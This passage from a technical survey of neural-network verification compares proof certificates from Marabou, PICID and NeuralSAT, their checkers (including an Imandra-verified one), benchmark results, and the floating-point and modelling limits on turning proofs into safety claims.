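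Writing Alethe proofs made Marabou take 1.2 to 1.6 times as long on UNSAT queries, but clause learning saved more time than the proofs added. On the UNSAT queries that every method solved, PICID was on average 2.3 to 5 times as fast as Marabou with Alethe proofs. With each query divided among 16 processor cores, it was 4 to 10 times as fast.

### Results on four benchmarks

The 2026 version of *PICID* reports results on four benchmarks from the verification competition: ACAS Xu, CERSYVE (networks that certify the safety of control systems), SafeNLP (text classifiers that should tolerate changes in wording) and MNIST_FC (classifiers of handwritten digits). Carcara, an independent checker for Alethe, checked the proofs from Marabou and PICID. Each cell gives the number of UNSAT answers, followed by the number whose proof Carcara fully accepted.

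| Benchmark | Queries | Neurons | Marabou with Alethe | PICID | PICID, parallel | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 300 | 82 / 82 | 95 / 94 | 110 / 98 | 135 / 58 |
| CERSYVE | 20 | 64–198 | 7 / 5 | 8 / 5 | 10 / 6 | – |
| SafeNLP | 1,080 | 128 | 202 / 156 | 246 / 200 | 263 / 216 | – |
| MNIST_FC | 540 | 512–1,024 | 165 / 157 | 209 / 201 | 215 / 207 | – |

These are small networks, and the developers left out the largest of the three MNIST_FC sizes. PICID can't yet handle a query with several alternative bad outputs, so the developers split each MNIST_FC query into nine. The 540 queries in the table come from 60 robustness questions, and confirming robustness for any one of them requires an UNSAT answer on all nine parts.

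The comparison also includes NeuralSAT, which writes proofs using a method from Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer's *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*. NeuralSAT solved all 180 ACAS Xu queries, 135 of them UNSAT, while the parallel PICID left 25 unsolved. One reason is that PICID avoids the fast methods that most leading verifiers use to estimate a network's outputs, because the results of those methods are hard to prove. The 5.7% figure from 2022 does not include the effect of giving up such methods.

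PICID's checker accepted proofs for 98 of its 110 UNSAT answers on ACAS Xu, whereas only 58 of NeuralSAT's 135 had a proof that passed. For another 22 of NeuralSAT's answers, the check ran out of time or memory, and the remaining 55 had no proof. NeuralSAT's proofs are also less detailed, and checking one means running an optimisation solver repeatedly. PICID is therefore the better choice for users who accept only checked answers, although NeuralSAT gives more answers in total.

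### How many answers have a valid proof

*PICID* reports that the verifier generated valid proofs in more than 99% of cases, while an earlier version of the paper gave 99.9%. The table supports the lower figure if one counts only the proofs that Carcara finished checking. In the parallel configuration, Carcara finished checking 532 proofs and fully accepted 527 of them, or 99.1%.

But the parallel PICID gave 598 UNSAT answers, so only 88% of them had a fully accepted proof. The other 71 divide as follows:

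| Outcome | UNSAT answers |
|---|---|
| Settled in preprocessing, so no proof exists | 54 |
| Carcara ran out of time or memory | 12 |
| Proof has holes | 3 |
| Carcara rejected the proof | 2 |

For a safety claim, 88% is the more relevant figure, because a user with no proof still has to trust the verifier. But it isn't an error rate, since the 54 answers from preprocessing may all be correct and a bigger machine might complete some of the 12 unfinished checks.

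Four of the five faulty proofs come from CERSYVE, where PICID gave only ten UNSAT answers. Carcara accepted the other six proofs there. On the other benchmarks, it accepted all but one of the 522 proofs it finished checking, and the exception belongs to an ACAS Xu query that earlier experiments had already found to be unstable. CERSYVE includes the smallest networks of the four benchmarks, so small networks can also have rounding problems. The high average acceptance rate depends heavily on which benchmarks the developers chose, and it could be lower for a new application that is more like CERSYVE.

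CERSYVE also had the clearest case of a proof revealing a wrong answer. On one query, Marabou found a bad input but PICID answered UNSAT. The holes in PICID's proof showed where in the search the mistake could be, and rounding may have caused it. In 2022, however, every failed leaf was a faulty proof of a correct answer. A user therefore can't rely on a proof with holes until an exact solver has filled them.

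The two proofs that Carcara rejected were for UNSAT answers that only PICID gave. Those answers may still be correct, but the rejections show why an outside check is useful. Either PICID's own test of its vectors missed an error, or the error was in another step of the proof.

### The time it takes to check

In 2022, checking a certificate usually took considerably less time than solving the query. Proof minimization made checking faster. On ACAS Xu, the average time for Marabou's own checker fell from 66 seconds to 8, while verification took almost five minutes. On the CORA benchmark of image classifiers, checking took longer than solving before minimization (1,633 seconds compared with 1,278). The most effective variant of minimization cut checking time to 266 seconds.

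The result with PICID depends on whether the search runs in parallel. The averages below are in seconds and cover only the UNSAT queries that every method solved.

| Benchmark | PICID: solving | PICID: checking | Parallel: solving | Parallel: checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 226 | 114 | 128 | 288 |
| CERSYVE | 64 | 27 | 30 | 27 |
| SafeNLP | 19 | 10 | 9 | 15 |
| MNIST_FC | 75 | 3 | 50 | 8 |

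Without parallel search, checking took at most about half as long as solving. Parallel search was faster, but on ACAS Xu and SafeNLP its proofs took longer to check than to find. The search ran on 16 cores, so it may still have used more computing power in total than checking did. The gap was much larger for NeuralSAT on ACAS Xu, where solving took 49 seconds and checking took 731.

PICID's developers suspect that the parallel proofs are slow to check because the workers don't share the clauses they learn. Each worker proves its own clauses, even if another has already proved something similar, and all these proofs end up in the same file. The developers plan to let workers share clauses together with their proofs. On ACAS Xu, parallel search currently gives PICID 15 more UNSAT answers but only four more accepted proofs, because Carcara ran out of time or memory on 11 of the parallel proofs.

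## Who checks the checker, and what a certificate leaves unproved

A user who relies on a certificate has to trust the checker instead of the verifier. Isac and colleagues wrote Marabou's original checker in C++ and proposed treating it as trusted code, as is common for proof checkers.

However, the checker uses floating-point arithmetic, and avoiding division doesn't prevent every rounding error. Suppose a checker computes the maximum of a combined equation by adding 10¹⁶, 1, −10¹⁶ and −0.5, in that order. The exact total is 0.5, so the vector proves nothing. But in double precision, 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶, so the checker gets −0.5 and accepts the vector. Numbers this large would be unusual in a real query, but the user has to trust that nothing similar happens on a smaller scale.

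NeuralSAT's checker also uses floating-point arithmetic, and it requires more trust because it relies on an optimisation solver, a large program of the same kind as the one behind MIPVerify's doubtful answers.

Carcara, which checks PICID's proofs, calculates with as many digits as it needs. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but *PICID* argues that it deserves more trust than a verifier because it is mature and open-source, checks small, detailed proof steps, and has far less code than PICID. A user who still has doubts can translate an Alethe proof into the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, which checks mathematical proofs step by step. The experiments in *PICID* used only Carcara to check proofs.

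Desmartin and colleagues went further and proved their checker correct, using the theorem prover Imandra.

| Checker | Arithmetic | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou's own | Floating-point | The C++ code and its rounding |
| NeuralSAT's | Floating-point | The checker and an optimisation solver |
| Carcara | Exact | The Rust code, which is fairly small |
| Imandra checker | Exact | Imandra itself |

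### A checker with its own proof

In principle, verifying Marabou itself would make certificates unnecessary. Desmartin and colleagues consider this nearly infeasible for such a large program, but a checker is small enough to verify. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes their first version, which moved the checker from C++ to Imandra. The later paper contains the full proof that the checker is sound.

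Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so the theorem is about the same code that the user runs. This removes a common source of error, in which someone proves an algorithm correct and then makes a mistake when programming it.

The checker uses a version of Farkas' lemma about linear polynomials, such as $x_1 - 2$. It writes each bound as an expression that can't be negative, so $x_1 \ge 2$ becomes $x_1 - 2 \ge 0$. A proof consists of any multiples of the equations and non-negative multiples of the bounds that add up to a negative constant.

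In the toy query's leaf where both ReLUs are active, for example, the Farkas vector gives the equation $-2x_1 + 2x_2 - b_2 = 0$. The checker then adds the three bounds that matter:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&(-2x_1 + 2x_2 - b_2)\\
&+ 2\,(x_1 - 2) + 2\,(1 - x_2) + (b_2 - 0) = -2
\end{aligned}
$$

All the variables cancel. If the leaf had a solution, the first line would be zero and each of the other terms would be at least zero, so the total couldn't be −2.

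Other researchers had already proved the usual matrix version of the lemma by computer, but those proofs depend on large matrix libraries. Imandra can automate more of the work with polynomials. The proof of the lemma still takes nearly 200 lines, and a further proof connects the polynomials to the lists of bounds and coefficients in the query.

The lemma covers the leaves. For the rest of the tree, Desmartin and colleagues had to prove that a split never loses a solution. The mathematical argument is short, because the input of a ReLU is either negative or not, but in the program a split overwrites a few entries in two long lists of bounds. The inactive case changes the bounds of $b$ and $f$, and the active case changes those of $b$ and of the extra variable for $f - b$. They had to go through every position in the lists and show that a solution still lies within the bounds in at least one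 of the two cases. They also had to assume that $b$, $f$ and the extra variable are at three different positions, since one change could otherwise overwrite another.

The main theorem then follows by induction from the leaves to the root. If the checker accepts a proof tree, no assignment satisfies all the equations, bounds and ReLUs of the query.

The theorem doesn't cover the lemmas that Marabou derives from the ReLUs, such as concluding $b \le 5$ from $f \le 5$. Desmartin and colleagues programmed a check for these lemmas but haven't proved it sound, and they switched the lemmas off in Marabou for their experiments. *PICID* objects on this basis that the checker lacks support for basic optimisations and therefore limits verification to small networks. The lemmas matter even in the toy query, where two of them replaced the whole three-leaf tree. Each lemma rule is a simple fact about max(x,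 0), so the missing soundness proof may not be very difficult, and Desmartin and colleagues call it the next logical step.

### What exact checking costs

Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on two sets of queries. One set concerns a network with 137 ReLUs that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide, and the other concerns a robot controller with 32 ReLUs. They left out the 50 of 506 proofs that were 5 MB or larger.

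| | Vehicle collisions | Robot controller |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
| Marabou: solving | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Marabou's own checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted every proof, which is mildly reassuring about the C++ checker. But the queries were easy, and a test in which every proof passes can't show whether the C++ checker would reject an invalid one.

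Checking a proof in Imandra took 4.56 to 4.76 times as long as Marabou took to solve the query and check the proof itself. Compared with the C++ checker alone, Imandra was roughly 900 times slower on the robot queries and 8,000 times slower on the vehicle queries. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the slowdown to exact arithmetic and to simple lists, which are convenient for proofs but slow to search. Better data structures might therefore recover some of the speed without weakening the guarantee.

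A more radical alternative is to verify networks inside a proof assistant from the start. Rocq-NN-Roll, by Andrei Aleksandrov, Malte Jackisch and Kim Völlinger (accepted at CAV 2026), does this in Rocq. It is designed for hyperproperties, which compare several runs of a network, such as the requirement that similar inputs always get similar outputs.

### From a proof to a safety claim

Even a perfect checker shows only that a particular set of equations, bounds and ReLUs has no solution. A safety claim needs much more, as an example in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) shows.

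A neural network steers a car along a straight road in a crosswind. The claim is that the car never leaves the road, provided that the wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step and the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25. At each step, the network receives the new sensor reading $s'$ and the previous one $s$, and outputs a change in velocity $c$. The property for the verifier is

$$|c + 2s' - s| < 1.25 \quad\text{whenever } |s| \le 3.25 \text{ and } |s'| \le 3.25$$

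To see why this is enough, suppose the car has just moved from position $p$ to $p'$. With no change in wind or steering, it would move by $p' - p$ again. The network adds $c$ and the wind adds a change $g$, so the next position is

$$p'' = 2p' - p + c + g$$

The readings are $s' = p' + e'$ and $s = p + e$, where $e'$ and $e$ are the sensor errors. The property says that $c = -2s' + s + d$, with $d$ between −1.25 and 1.25. Substituting all this makes the positions cancel:

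$$p'' = -2e' + e + d + g$$

This is less than 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 + 1 = 3 in either direction, so the next sensor reading is below 3.25 and the property applies again. A car that starts at rest in the middle of the road, with no wind, stays within 3 units of the middle forever.

In this argument, Marabou proves only the inequality about $c$. Daggitt and colleagues proved the rest in four proof assistants. Their tool, Vehicle, translates one statement of the property into both Marabou queries and the proof assistant's language, so nobody has to copy it by hand. They used the same approach to prove that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe indefinitely.

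The proof assistant takes Marabou's finding as an axiom. A verified checker could eventually replace that axiom with a proof, and Desmartin and colleagues plan to connect theirs to Vehicle. Until then, the claim about the car depends on several conditions with quite different kinds of support:

| Condition | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The property keeps the car on the road | A proof, given the assumptions about wind and sensor |
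| The query matches the property and the network | Trust in the translation and in preprocessing |
| The query has no solution | The certificate |
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | Imandra's theorem, for certificates without ReLU lemmas |
| The running network behaves like the verified one | Separate evidence about rounding and deployment |

Properties are often harder to justify than this one. For an image classifier, a proof of robustness to small pixel changes doesn't cover fog or an unfamiliar camera angle, because nobody knows how to describe those as simple bounds on pixels. Yizhak Elboher, Guy Katz and colleagues are working on generating properties automatically (in Dutertre and Könighofer, 2026, *Proceedings of the 26th Conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design*), but someone still has to decide whether a generated property is the right one.

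Certificates also don't cover preprocessing, in which Marabou simplifies the query about the network before the search. The certificate starts from the simplified version, so if preprocessing wrongly removed a bad input, the answer could be false even if every later step were correct. When preprocessing settles the whole query, as it did for some of PICID's answers, there is no proof to check. *PICID* leaves proofs of preprocessing for future work and notes that they have been a challenge for SMT solvers too.

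Rounding the numbers in a query as it is read can change whether the query has a solution. Suppose a query requires $x = y + z$, with $x$ at most 0.3, $y$ at least 0.1 and $z$ at least 0.2. This query has exactly one solution, but double precision stores 0.1 and 0.2 as slightly larger numbers and 0.3 as a slightly smaller one, so the stored query has none. An exact checker would be right to accept a proof of UNSAT for the stored query, although the original query is SAT. The first version of the field's standard query format made this harder to resolve because users couldn't specify which kind of numbers they meant.

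### The network that actually runs

Jia and Rinard found misclassified images in ranges that MIPVerify had declared safe. They argue that exact verification is valid only for a network that also computes exactly. Certificates don't solve this problem, because even a valid proof covers only the function the network would compute without rounding errors.

Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity studied the problem more directly in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025). They built networks that detect the precision of the arithmetic or the order of the additions, and behave differently as a result. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

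In double precision, (1 + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ is 0, but 1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) is 1. A malicious designer could hide this sum in a network that behaves well when the result is 1 and badly when it is 0. In exact arithmetic the result is always 1, so a proof would correctly show that the exact network is safe, but the network could still behave badly on a device that computes 0.

One remedy is to bound the rounding error and prove the inequality with a margin that covers it. For the car, Marabou could prove the inequality with 1.24 instead of 1.25. An engineer would then have to show that rounding never changes $c$ by more than 0.01, whatever order the software adds the terms in. This should work for many ordinary networks, whose rounding errors are small. It would also expose the hidden sum, because the largest possible error in that sum is far bigger than the margin.

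Another remedy is to run a network that doesn't need floating-point arithmetic. A quantized network uses whole numbers of limited size, and a binarized network restricts most weights and neuron outputs to two values. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, as long as the total fits in the number format, so different devices can produce identical results. These networks can be less accurate, and the verifier has to model their arithmetic correctly. Marabou's certificates would need extra rules to cover them, but Desmartin and colleagues expect the sign function, which binarized networks typically use, to be relatively straightforward to support.

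### Proofs for outsiders

Certificates are most useful to someone who trusts neither the developer nor the verifier, such as an aviation regulator assessing a collision-avoidance network. The regulator can check the certificate with a checker of its choice instead of accepting the developer's word or running a verifier and trusting its result.

The regulator still needs the network, because the network's weights are the coefficients in the equations. It should also build the query independently, since a dishonest developer could supply a valid proof about a different network. It also has to examine the rounding on the actual device, because a hostile designer could exploit that rounding.

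*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Clark Barrett wrote with David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others, makes a much broader case for such proofs. It proposes that an AI system should come with a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a proof certificate anyone can audit. The car example has small versions of these parts: the equations for wind and movement, the requirement to stay on the road, and the combined proof. The British research agency ARIA funds work on this idea through its Safeguarded AI programme, which also supported Ekaterina Komendantskaya's work on the Imandra checker.

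Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, so a guarantee about the real world can only be as good as the model that connects those symbols to the world. For the most serious risks, such as those involving biology, the world may be too complicated to model and its current state too hard to measure. He adds that outsiders would need continuing physical inspections to confirm that the deployed system still matches the one in the proof.

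The car example partly supports both sides. The proof covers an unlimited number of time steps, which no amount of testing could do. But a single gust stronger than the model's limit voids the guarantee, and the model leaves out bends, other cars and pedestrians. Dickson's objection seems strongest for general-purpose AI, where nobody has comparable equations for the consequences of an answer.

The networks verified so far are very small, with at most 1,024 neurons in PICID's experiments. Language models have billions of weights and use curved functions, for which Marabou doesn't produce proofs. Faster checkers alone wouldn't make it possible to verify language models, because nobody knows how to translate a requirement such as "never help anyone build a weapon" into bounds on a network's outputs.
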